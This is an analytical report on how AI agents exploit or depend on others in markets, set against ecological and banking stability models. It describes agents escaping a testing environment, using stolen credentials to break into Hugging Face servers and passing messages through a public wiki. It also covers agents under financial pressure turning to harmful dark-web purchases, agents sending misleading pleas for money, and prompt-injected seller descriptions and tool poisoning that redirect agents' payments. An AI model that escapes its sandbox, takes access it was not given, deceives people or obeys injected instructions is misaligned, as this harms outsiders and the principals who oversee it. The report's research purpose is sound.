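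Filtering also favoured large companies. Reiley and Rao argue that economies of scale in blocking spam helped concentrate email among a few providers. In the Storm tests, a commercial filter at the researchers' university department let through about 19 times as large a share of pharmacy spam as Gmail did. This fits their argument, although the tests were too small to rank filters. In an agent economy, the platforms best able to detect fraud would probably attract most honest buyers and sellers, and could then charge them more or exclude newcomers.

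An agent can also lose more than a person from each fraudulent message that gets through. Suppose 85% of the offers an agent receives are fraudulent, and its filter catches 99% of those while wrongly rejecting 1% of honest offers. About 5% of the offers that pass are still fraudulent. A person who receives a spam email usually deletes it and loses a few seconds. An agent with permission to pay might accept a fraudulent offer, so it would need a stricter filter than email does, and that filter would reject more honest sellers.

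## Exploitation among AI agents so far

How often an AI agent accepts a fraudulent offer depends on the model behind it and on the market where it shops. Researchers have begun to measure both effects, mostly in simulated markets with no real money at stake. Outside these experiments, the evidence consists of a few security incidents, complaints from people who receive agents' emails, and what agents or their owners have published about their own finances. There are also forecasts of what agents may soon be able to do.

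### Dishonest sellers and shopping agents

Researchers at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents did both the buying and the selling. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave each customer an assistant agent that searched for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for the offer it chose. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 and 300. A customer's gain from a purchase was

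U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, and P is the price. F is 1 if the business offers everything the customer asked for, including extras such as parking, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items.

Suppose a meal costs $20 on average, so V is $40. A customer who pays $20 at a suitable restaurant gains $20. If the agent instead pays $20 to a restaurant without the parking the customer needs, the customer loses $20 and the restaurant keeps the money.

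To see whether businesses could cause such losses on purpose, the researchers wrote dishonest descriptions for some of them. Some descriptions listed fake awards or invented reviews. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or contained text disguised as a system instruction to choose only this business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the most alarming fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse. When given fake instructions, they often sent all their payments to the dishonest business, whose owner would keep the gain in a real market.

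These models are now old, so the ranking is of little use today, but a weakness they all shared may matter more. When several businesses made offers, the agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later offers, but it was smaller in some cases. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. Even that would reward businesses for speed more than for price or quality, and a dishonest seller could often win business from such agents by answering first, without needing a clever trick.

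Longer lists of search results also left customers worse off. When the researchers increased the number of results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Many unsuitable offers can therefore greatly reduce customers' gains even if every seller is honest.

Customers in the simulated market could not leave reviews, claim refunds or avoid a business that had cheated them. The experiment therefore shows that some agents were easy to cheat once, but not whether a dishonest seller would stay in business.

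Agents can also cheat without a dishonest description to copy. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in five simulated economic scenarios, each with three settings for the agent's intent. One violation it counted was one-sided overpricing, which the models committed in 0% to 13% of cases in one setting. In another, the rate was 2% for GLM-5, 4% for GPT-5.4, about 50% for o3-mini and Qwen3-Max, and 62% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. These rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action, so customers would encounter overpricing less often than the figures suggest. Because the same model can be fairly honest in one setting and overcharge half the time in another, it is hard to certify a model as safe for trade in general.

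### Outsiders who redirect an agent's payments

A thief can steal from an agent without selling it anything by inducing it to pay the wrong account. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a study from Ariel University in Israel, looks for such weaknesses in Google's AP2 payment standard, a Fetch.AI toolkit for building agents, and CoralOS, a server that coordinates groups of agents. It lists 33 flaws, one of which is an attack that combines three of the others.

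Most of the flaws are in the platforms, so attackers can exploit them regardless of which model an agent runs. One attack also depends on the model. An attacker lists a payment service in a marketplace, and its description includes a false compliance rule requiring agents to send payments to the attacker's account. The platform always delivered the description, but the attack worked only if the agent obeyed the rule.

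| Model | Share of trials in which the attack changed the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash, Mistral | 99–100% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro | 0% |

Louck attributes the zeros to alignment training and describes the Llama model as non-aligned. But Llama did far better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI certainly trained to behave well, so something else must also have mattered.

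All 1,440 trials together cost $0.72, or a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, an attacker who earned $20 from each success would profit if more than one in 40,000 attempts worked. A real attacker might pay less, because the victim's principal pays for the model that reads the description.

Nobody lost real money in this experiment, because the payments ran on a test network. Louck tried most of the CoralOS attacks and one of the Fetch.AI attacks on running systems, but established most of the others by analysing published code. The tests also used each platform's default settings. A principal who let an agent pay only accounts on an approved list would block the redirected payment, but would also keep out every new seller.

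People have taken goods from agents without any technical attack. The AI developer Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, telling it to make a profit and warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. *The Wall Street Journal* later tried something similar with a newer model. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that the agent offered all its stock for free, ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and went bankrupt, and that the newspaper ended the trial after three weeks. The customers gained at the expense of the trial's funders.

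Andon Labs, the testing company that partnered with Anthropic on Anthropic's shop, has since opened AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One of them, in San Francisco, began with $100,000 and a three-year lease. With that much money from its owners, a shop can stay open for a long time whether or not it makes a profit.

### Businesses that turn to harmful income

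Most agents don't have $100,000 behind them. Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Coke*, a position paper from ETH Zurich for the NeurIPS conference, studied what agents do when the businesses they run start to lose money. The work had three phases:

1. Agents ran businesses in a simulated supply chain, where ordinary failures of coordination could push a business into debt.
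2. Agents under financial pressure chose among tools that could win the money back.
3. Agents with a web browser reached a simulated checkout whose design obscured the illegal context of the purchase.

The businesses often went bankrupt. Pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents used and how often, and the solutions they found were often harmful, including activities on the dark web. The project covers 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. In December 2026 the researchers repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two versions altered to remove their refusals.

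Exploitation can therefore arise when an agent with an ordinary goal runs low on funds and turns to harmful methods, even if no principal built it to exploit others and there was no selection among copies. A hungry animal may likewise take risks that a well-fed one avoids. A principal can reduce this pressure by refilling the agent's account, or increase it by telling the agent to cover its own costs.

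The experiment has the same weakness as the grid test in which Masumori and Ikegami told agents they could attack. The researchers supplied the harmful tools, so the results show that agents will use such tools but not that they would look for them. Decisions within one run also affect one another, so the 53,000 decisions are much weaker evidence than 53,000 independent tests.

In these simulations, the agent's own business gained, and the victims would be people outside it. The bankruptcies came from poor coordination, so they don't show that the businesses preyed on one another.

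### Stolen access and computing power

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) also describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents used a public wiki to leave messages for one another. The agents took access to servers in the first case and space on someone else's website in the second. They were working towards goals that people had set, so they stole to finish a task rather than to support themselves.

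Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay, blames very lax security in the testing environments and argues that the agents did what their developers had trained them to do. He may be right about the agents' motives, but Hugging Face still suffered the break-in. The incident also shows that an agent can exploit an outsider and bring its own principal only trouble.

The flaws Louck found could have similar uses. CoralOS exposed the credentials that identify individual agents, and anyone who obtained an agent's credentials could act as that agent. Other flaws let an agent override the model its platform had chosen, which could presumably increase the platform's bill if the new model was more expensive. Another type of flaw let two nearly simultaneous requests draw on the same payment authorisation. In tests with two parallel processes, this happened in 30% to 57% of trials, depending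 on how long the system took to record the first request. When the researchers synchronised the requests, it happened in every trial.

Forecasts go much further. According to Netzwoche's *Anthropic warnt vor sich selbst replizierenden KI-Modellen* (2026), experiments at Anthropic suggest small models may soon be able to copy themselves onto networked devices such as TV boxes, without a data centre. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ortutay reports Amodei's estimate that a network of AI bots spread by malware could cause billions of dollars in damage.

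An agent running on hijacked devices would avoid its daily running cost, which is the main cost in the invasion condition. It could then survive without earning enough to rent a computer. It would be a parasite on the devices' owners, who would pay for the electricity. But a TV box can run only a small model, and small models are easier to deceive and probably worse at earning money.

### Crawlers and distillation

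AI systems take mostly text from websites. Crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, collect it to train models or to answer users' questions. This benefits the crawlers' owners but harms the websites. Operators of public websites, especially wikis, have complained of higher costs and unstable service, and often can't tell who is sending the crawlers.

In *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that web traffic from AI agents has grown by nearly 8,000% and is changing how websites make money. That is about an 80-fold increase, but the total could still be small. If agents had started at 0.01% of all traffic, they would now account for less than 1%.

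The damage also depends on how many people get answers from an AI assistant instead of visiting the publisher's website. Suppose a website earns $1 in advertising per thousand readers. If a crawler copies a page once and an assistant then answers 10,000 people who would otherwise have visited, the website loses $10 in advertising, plus the tiny cost of serving the page to the crawler. If none of those people would have visited, it loses only the cost of serving the page.

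Charging for access would turn some of this scrounging into trade. With a payment standard such as x402, a publisher could charge $10 for the page in this example. In the producer–scrounger model, such charges raise the finder's share, so more people can afford to produce original work. Charging is difficult because the website can't tell whether a crawler will answer ten readers or ten million. A crawler that hides its identity can also avoid paying.

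Some websites set traps for bots instead. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email from an agent that had checked the sign-up forms of 477 servers running Lemmy, a discussion platform. By the agent's count, 257 servers required an application, and eight of those forms contained an instruction meant for language models. One instruction was for bots to ignore the other questions and answer a sum, which would reveal that the applicant was a bot. This resembles the bait that drained blockchain bots, but it protects the website and takes nothing from the bot.

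Companies that crawl the web can in turn have their own models exploited through distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a rival's model without permission.

Critics who call this theft point out that the rival avoids most of the cost of the original research, and that developers' terms of service typically forbid it. Defenders reply that the technique is standard, that the rival has often paid for the answers, and that the stronger model also learned from other people's work. These arguments don't establish whether the original developer lost anything. Suppose it earns $1 million by selling answers to a rival, then loses $5 million in profit when the rival's cheaper model attracts its customers. It is $4 million worse off,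 yet in an income chart the rival appears only as a customer. If the rival's customers could never have afforded the original model, the developer loses no sales to the rival and is $1 million better off.

Crawling and distillation together form a three-level chain of scrounging, in which the developer of a strong model uses writers' work and a rival developer uses the strong model's outputs. But the scroungers are companies, not agents, and each can profit from the work of the level below without that level's losses becoming its income.

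### Malicious add-ons

Add-ons give agents new abilities. They may be instructions and code from a skill marketplace, or servers that connect an agent to outside tools through a standard called MCP. An agent often has to trust whatever is in the description of an add-on it installs.

Louck cites other researchers' findings that 26.1% of skill registries contained at least one vulnerability and that platforms had 157 confirmed malicious entries in total. The 26.1% is probably a share of individual skills, since there are few registries. Louck also cites findings that 7.2% of MCP servers were vulnerable and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the agent. At the 5.5% rate, an agent that connected to ten random servers would have a 43% chance of connecting to at least one with signs of tool poisoning.

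In practice the chance is probably lower, because people tend to pick popular tools. A vulnerability also only makes exploitation possible, and many vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. The 157 malicious entries are better evidence of intent, but nobody can tell whether writing them is profitable without a record of what they took. If it is, the author gains at the expense of the agent's principal. This resembles a backdoored phishing kit, although most people who install an agent skill aren't criminals.

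### Agents told to earn their keep

An agent that had to support itself by exploiting others would need to take more from them than it costs to run. Few agents seem to earn that much by any means.

The news site 404 Media received an email from an agent called Kudzu, which ran on a laptop and had instructions to earn money. Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, found the email long and incoherent, but the linked blog post stated clearly that Kudzu's owner had spent $147.17 on computing and that Kudzu had earned nothing. Kudzu wrote in the email that six markets had valued its work at zero because other software already did the same things for free.

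The blog samiopenlife, written by an agent with a budget of $30 a day, reports $50 in income over 79 days, against $2,370 in costs. *I am an autonomous AI agent*, by another agent, Olivia (2026), reports two sales of a $27 programming aid in ten weeks. An agent called Earendel earned more, according to its owner's account, *I gave my AI agent $50*. It started with $50 and reached its goal of earning $750 for its own computer. On the first day it made $3.55 from a set of prompts. On the second, a Reddit post by the owner attracted more than 200,000 views, and downloads rose from 43 to 156. The owner's publicity and the novelty of the story therefore contributed to the agent's success.

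| Agent | Period | Income | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudzu | – | $0 | $147.17 |
| Writer of samiopenlife | 79 days | $50 | $2,370 |
| Olivia | Ten weeks | $54 | – |
| Earendel | A few weeks | At least $750, according to its owner | – |

These figures come from the agents or their owners and are not a representative sample. They may overrepresent failures, because a failing agent has a reason to write to journalists, while a profitable one may prefer to avoid attention. The agent that writes samiopenlife earned 63 cents a day, which covered only 2% of its costs, but almost all of that income would be profit if it could run on a hijacked device.

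Schneier also published an email from an agent named Tenner, which had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Tenner wrote that it failed because of tests that screen out bots, blocks on its internet address, rules against new accounts, and payment services that took two days to pay out, and that no identity check stopped it in twenty hours. In a marketplace it looked at where agents compete for tasks, the advertised rewards were about twice the amounts set aside to pay them. The only task that could pay quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a pot of $10.50. Even the winner would lose $2.77 unless the stake is returned, in which case the task may be honest. Tenner couldn't afford to enter either way.

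### The agents that asked for $20

The largest known experiment with self-supporting agents is iLands, a commercial platform that the start-up PawLogic launched in July 2026. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote in a post reproduced by Smith (2026) that the platform had more than 27,000 agents, each spending an average of 230 tokens a day. These tokens are the platform's own units, not the tokens that measure text, and 1,000 of them represent about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. An agent that runs out goes into "Deep Rest", from which it can recover.

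The average agent therefore costs 23 cents a day, and a single $20 sale would cover its costs for 87 days. The whole population costs about $6,200 a day, equal to about 310 such sales. Only 173 agents were in Deep Rest, but the others were not necessarily earning enough to cover their costs, because the starting balance lasts an average agent 13 to 43 days, many of the agents were probably new, and Tang wrote that the company was covering much of the cost.

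Some of the agents looked for customers by email. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen such messages in six weeks. An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform, that its listing had received no orders in 26 days, and that it needed work to survive. Its profile picture appeared to show a child. The plea was misleading because an agent that runs out of tokens keeps its memory and can wake up again.

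*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) lists other offers, including checking facts for $20, describing surveillance footage, and explaining what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI welfare, told Koebler and Maiberg that he had received about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for money in some way. Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found no instruction from the platform or any person to send the emails. The company then added a way to unsubscribe.

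If Tang is right, the begging arose much as harmful choices did in *Claude Coke*, from agents that had a shrinking balance, a way to reach strangers and nobody checking their methods. But PawLogic had created those conditions. According to its launch announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), an agent's experiences update its memory and turn successful methods into reusable skills. An agent that got $20 by pleading could therefore keep the method and use it again.

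Reports differ on who would benefit. Koebler and Maiberg think the agents' owners could in theory make money. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), written by a freelancer who received more than a dozen pitches in three days, argues that the agents work only to pay for their own tokens. In that case the income goes to PawLogic and its computing suppliers. PawLogic also benefits from agents that never sell anything, because it plans to train future models on records of their behaviour. It may therefore have a reason to keep thousands of unprofitable agents running, regardless of the burden on the people they write to.

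So far the emails seem to be a failed attempt to live off people. The recipients lose time, but most of the senders spend tokens without earning any money, so this is not yet exploitation.

### Whether agents live off other agents

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Case | Evidence | What was taken | Who gained, or would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest sellers | Experiment | Customers' money | The seller's owner |
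| Redirected payments | Experiment | Customers' money | An outside attacker |
| The newspaper's vending machine | Experiment with real goods | Stock | Customers |
| Businesses in *Claude Coke* | Experiment | Money from harmful activities | The agent's business |
| Hugging Face break-in | Incident | Access to servers | The agents, in pursuing a task |
| Self-copying models | Forecast | Computing power | The agent or whoever released it |
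| Crawlers | Repeated incidents | Text and server capacity | The crawlers' owners |
| Distillation | Disputed practice | A model's abilities | A rival developer |
| Malicious add-ons | Incidents | Data, money or control | The add-on's author |
| Emails from iLands | Incident | Recipients' time | Hardly anyone |

People exploited the vending-machine agent, and people write the malicious add-ons. Crawlers exploit people on behalf of the crawlers' owners. In the simulated market, one AI agent could profit at another's expense, but the researchers had written the dishonest descriptions and the money belonged to customers. None of these cases shows an AI agent that lives by exploiting agents that exploit others, as the thief who baited JaredFromSubway did on Ethereum.

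A third level made up of AI agents may already exist through ordinary trade. PawLogic's announcement describes agents on iLands that split up a client's project and hire other agents. The client is at level 1, the agent that takes the job at level 2 and its subcontractor at level 3. If both agents are paid fairly, nobody is exploited, but the announcement doesn't give the amounts paid.

The same announcement describes a group of agents, called Sanctuary, that pooled tokens to rescue others from dormancy. When the platform set a daily limit on transfers, the group began recording debts. This mutual aid would also suit scroungers, who could spend freely and rely on the others to rescue them. If starting balances can be transferred, an agent could also live by theft, since 10,000 tokens taken from one new agent would last it 43 days at the average rate. The limit on transfers would slow such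 a theft, and a more capable thief would probably use tokens faster.

PawLogic reports no thefts of this kind in its launch announcement, but a company would be unlikely to mention them there. It records what each agent owned, what it did and how others responded, so it could work out how many agents got most of their tokens from other agents and what they gave in return.

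## Dependency chains in compute, energy and models

Agents on iLands rely on a dependency chain, however they divide their tokens. Each agent needs a language model to work, the model runs in a data centre, and the data centre needs chips and electricity. The data centre often belongs to a cloud company that rents out computers.

Dependence is easy to mistake for exploitation because both can leave one side with most of the money. Suppose an agent earns $6 a day and pays $5 for its model. If the provider raises its price by 90 cents, the agent keeps only 10 cents a day. But it would earn nothing without the model, so both sides still gain and the relation is mutualism. The provider can take nearly all of the gain if the agent has no alternative.

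### Who supplies an agent

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers build on. The cloud market is somewhat less concentrated. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and three companies received 61% of it (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Their share was 63% a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*). These cloud figures cover all cloud computing, not only its use for AI agents.

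Chip supply is the most concentrated link in the chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI models. Google and Amazon design some of their own, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, including theirs. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Electricity supply is concentrated locally. Thousands of companies generate power, but a data centre usually draws on one regional grid.

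| Link | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | About 80% of the market |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 26%, 19% and 16% of spending |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Most advanced AI chips |
| Machines for making the chips | ASML | The only supplier of its kind |
| Electricity | The regional grid | Usually one per data centre |

Concentration matters most where a replacement takes a long time to find, as it did with the banks that handled spammers' card payments. An operator can switch an agent to another model within minutes if the software allows it. Moving to another cloud may take weeks, and building a new chip factory takes years. Some companies also supply several links in the chain. For example, an operator can run Google's Gemini on Google's cloud, using chips that Google designed.

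### How agents compete for energy

An agent normally pays to use a model, and the data centre's owner pays for the electricity, so agents compete for energy through the price of computing. Suppose a data centre has room for 1,000 agents and 1,500 want to run. The price rises until 500 stop running, leaving the 1,000 that earn the most from the same amount of computing. A parasite that earns $20 a day can therefore displace an honest agent that earns $6, even if the two never deal with each other.

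A rise in the price of electricity increases agents' running costs by a smaller percentage. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of computing, doubling its price raises that cost by 10%. The fake-invoice parasite that costs $5 a day to run would then cost $5.50 and need 275 attempts a day to break even, instead of 250. A shortage of chips could raise the price of computing much further, because agents can bid it up to whatever their owners will pay.

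If cheaper computing halved its running cost, the parasite would need only 125 attempts a day and could survive in a market with half as many victims. Cheaper computing helps honest agents in the same way, and whether they or the parasite benefit more depends on how much each earns from the extra work it can afford.

Agents that trade electricity are an exception, because they can affect its price directly. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine a power market in which an optimistic forecast leads several trading bots to buy. Other bots see the price rising and buy too, and news of the rise attracts more buyers. If the higher price lasted, data centres on the same grid could charge more for computing, and the bots would pay part of the increase they had caused. The scenario is hypothetical, but Darius and colleagues cite evidence of herding in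 energy markets during financial crises and pandemics.

### When a model changes price or disappears

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that many businesses may face new risks at once if a provider withdraws a model they all use. An agent's prompts, memories and skills would survive, but another model might interpret them differently. In Regmi's simulated town, replacing the model changed every outcome measured. Adapters usually fit only the model they were made for. A company can pay someone to retest and repair its agent, but an agent that supports itself has to pay for this from its savings, probably while earning nothing.

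A price rise removes the agents with the thinnest margins first. Suppose 1,000 agents each pay $5 a day for the same model, and their daily incomes are spread evenly between $5 and $10. If the price rises by 20%, about 200 of them immediately start losing money. If they all stop, the provider's revenue falls from $5,000 to $4,800 a day, although it saves the cost of serving them. Their owners may instead move them to a rival model, where the extra demand could raise the price for existing users.

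### How failures travel

An agent that needs five suppliers, each working 99.9% of the time and failing independently, loses about 44 hours a year to outages. With one such supplier, it would lose about nine. The 44-hour estimate is optimistic, because one supplier's failure often causes another's.

In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's data centres in London. A badly configured control system made the failure worse. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's cloud services had problems for about six hours, affecting banks, courts and hospitals. In March, drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had also cut power and forced customers to move their work elsewhere.

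Failures can also spread between computers that do the same job. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed for nearly 24 hours in 74 countries and territories (Kerravala, *Six days, six outages*, 2026). The cause was a software defect present since July. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary conditions exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto servers that handled email, and use in North America was at its daily peak. The overloaded servers stopped responding, and the system automatically redistributed their traffic to other servers.

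Redistributing work among servers normally protects users, but it can also spread an overload. Ten servers running at 80% of capacity can absorb the work of two that fail. If a third fails, the other seven would have to run at 114%, so they would fail too. In Microsoft's case, safeguards that should have kept the problem within one region also failed.

In *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail*, Rijo (2026) reports that email traffic was 85% below normal for nearly 18 hours, then rose to 19% above normal as delayed messages arrived. The recovery could also cause problems for agents that act on each message as soon as they receive it, since they might place a day's worth of orders within minutes.

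Model providers had outages too. *Is Claude down for you?* (McNeal, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's Claude models had problems on 5 August 2026 from about 3 a.m. until around noon Eastern time. On 24 August, requests to several Claude models failed more often than usual for 2 hours and 46 minutes. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Anthropic's chat site, programming tool and API among the affected services. Some requests still succeeded, but switching to a different Claude model would not have been a reliable fix on either day.

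A second provider helps an agent a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Two such providers that each work 99.9% of the time would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime is shared, perhaps because both rent computers from the same cloud, both would be down for about 53 minutes a year.

### Why the type of relation matters

Outages remove a supplier altogether. In 1972 the biologist Robert May studied what happens after a much smaller disturbance, such as a slight fall in each population. He showed that a large community with random interactions will probably return to its previous state only if

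σ√(SC) < d

S is the number of species, and C is the probability that one species directly affects another. σ is the standard deviation of the strengths of those effects, a measure of how strong they typically are. d is self-regulation, the rate at which each population would return to normal without influence from the others. In an agent economy, crowding provides some self-regulation, because a strategy that grows too large earns less.

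May's result surprised ecologists, who had believed that rich, complex communities were more stable than simple ones. His random communities contain every kind of relation, however. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, a draft of a paper that appeared in 2012, worked out the condition for communities with only one kind:

Predator–prey: σ√(SC) × (1 − 2/π) < d

Mutualist: σ(S − 1)C × √(2/π) < d

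These formulas assume that the strengths follow a normal distribution, with signs that fit the type of relation. The table applies them to 100 species with C = 0.1, σ = 0.4 and d = 1. With these values, about ten other species directly affect each one.

| Type of relation | Left side of the condition | Stable? | Largest stable community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.26 | No | 62 species |
| Predator–prey | 0.46 | Yes | 473 species |
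| Mutualist | 3.2 | No | 32 species |

Predation is stabilising here because it counteracts disturbances. If prey become more numerous, predators increase too and bring prey numbers back down. Mutualism amplifies disturbances, because when one partner declines, the other does worse and gives less help in return, so the first declines further. Mutualist effects are also all positive, whereas the positive and negative effects in a random community partly cancel out.

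Mutual dependence can be more fragile than exploitation. Suppose a hundred agents each buy from and sell to about ten others. When one loses income, it buys less from its suppliers, which then buy less from theirs, possibly including the first agent. A hundred agents that cheat one another might recover from the same shock more easily, though the fraud would still harm its victims.

Realistic feeding patterns reduce the stability advantage of predation. For another set of values, Allesina and Tang simulated 1,000 communities of each kind and size to find the largest size at which at least half were stable. The limit was 745 species when predators and prey were paired at random, 295 when the links followed a more realistic food web pattern, 50 for pure competition and 18 for pure mutualism. Having many weak links made predator–prey communities less stable, contrary to a common belief among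 ecologists.

The condition applies only to small disturbances near an equilibrium, which an agent economy may never reach. It also does not account for owners who refill a wallet or replace a supplier.

The most serious omission in May's test here is one-way dependence. A cloud company can stop a small agent from working but is barely affected if the agent stops. If every effect in a chain runs in one direction, the chain always passes the test as long as d is positive, because no disturbance can return to where it started. Yet a single power cut can stop every agent in the chain, so the test can't identify a supplier whose failure would stop them all, although it can identify a group of agents that might destabilize one another.

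### Food webs with clear layers

Rainforests and coral reefs persist, even though large food webs should be unstable if they behave like May's random communities. In *Trophic coherence determines food-web stability*, Johnson, Domínguez-García and colleagues (2014) propose that part of the explanation is how neatly species fall into layers. For each feeding link, they measure the difference in trophic level between the consumer and the species it eats. These differences always average 1, and their standard deviation, q, measures how disorderly the web is. If every consumer eats only species exactly one level below it, q is 0.

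Johnson and colleagues count every food source equally. In the forecast market from the worked example of trophic levels, this puts buyers at level 1, service agents at 2, copiers at 2.5 and bait agents at 3.25. The five payment links span 1, 1.5, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.75 levels, so q is about 0.35. If copiers sold only to buyers, every link would span one level and q would be 0.

Johnson and colleagues compared how much self-regulation 46 real food webs would each need to be stable. Complexity, measured by the average number of links per species, accounted for 46% of the variation in this amount, and q for 60%. Cannibalism also stabilises a food web by limiting a species' own numbers. When they removed it from the data, complexity accounted for 51% of the variation and q for 80%. They also proved that a perfectly layered web is always stable if all its links have the same strength. In their simulations,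 sufficiently coherent webs could even become more stable as they grew.

Size alone is therefore a poor guide to fragility. A large market in which agents sell only to the layer directly below them might be more stable than a small one where everyone sells to everyone. But the 46 webs contain only feeding relations, and most trade is mutualistic, so the result may not apply to markets. MacKay and colleagues found that American industry was far less neatly layered than a Scottish estuary, but this doesn't show that it is closer to collapse.

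### From food webs to banks

In 2011 May and Andrew Haldane, of the Bank of England, applied ecological ideas to finance in a *Nature* analysis of how failures spread among banks that lend to one another. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, including $20 of loans to other banks, and owes $95. If its other $80 of assets loses more than $5, or 6.25%, the bank can't repay everyone, and some of the losses fall on the banks that lent to it. Those banks may then fail too. Trouble also spreads when banks sell the same assets at once, which pushes down the price, or stop lending out of fear.

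Haldane and May also warned that diversification can make each bank safer but the whole system more dangerous. Suppose there are two banks and two investments. In any year, each investment has a 10% chance of a moderate loss, which ruins a bank that holds nothing else, and a 2% chance of a huge loss, which ruins a bank even if only half its money is in that investment.

| | Each bank holds one investment | Each bank holds half of both |
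|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 12% | 5.0% |
| Chance that both fail | 1.4% | 5.0% |

Each bank has more than halved its own risk, but both now fail at the same time. An operator who chooses the most reliable model on the market may be making a similar trade. The choice is sensible for that operator, but if all operators make it, their agents fail at the same time.

The comparison with ecology drew objections. Haldane and May themselves noted that today's ecosystems have survived long selection, while governments rescue large failing banks. In the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson warned against basing policy on an analogy. Financial systems also differ from food webs because people react to what they expect. Depositors may empty a bank because they fear that others will. Agents could cause similar runs. Darius and colleagues list among their risks a system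 that collapses because some agents stop trusting the others and leave.

These objections are stronger against May's stability condition, which treats the effects between actors as fixed, than against the calculation of who loses what when a bank defaults. That calculation is accounting and doesn't depend on ecology. For agents, the equivalent would be a record of who owes whom and who supplies whom.

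### Many agents on the same few models

Banks can also fail together even if they don't lend to one another. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, calls one cause algorithmic coupling: banks that use similar AI systems make similar decisions, so one flaw or attack may affect them all. In its formula, the coupling is stronger when two banks share suppliers.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how alike models are. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its orders that the gap between price and worth could explain, then compared what remained. If these leftover parts have variance v and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

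(1 − ρ)v/N + ρv

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, because independent quirks cancel out, but the second term, ρv, stays the same. In the experiment, v was 0.021 and ρv was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such agents would remove only about half of the variance. With independent quirks, seven agents would have reduced the variance to 0.003. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for agents that share one model, showing that the average loss in the worst cases has a minimum that adding agents can't lower.

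More capable models had more similar leftovers, but models from the same provider were not detectably more alike than others. If that holds generally, buying from several providers protects an operator against outages much better than against shared mistakes. The evidence is limited to seven models, and their 21 pairs are not independent because each model appears in six. A higher correlation also raises the floor only if the leftovers don't shrink too.

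Agents that run on different models may also behave alike when they have a reason to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes the similarity agents have by default from the similarity they adopt because matching others benefits them. It argues that mixing models may not be enough to prevent shared failures, since the agents can still coordinate. Darius and colleagues add that closely connected agents may copy one another's bad decisions out of misplaced trust, even if they would have decided differently alone.

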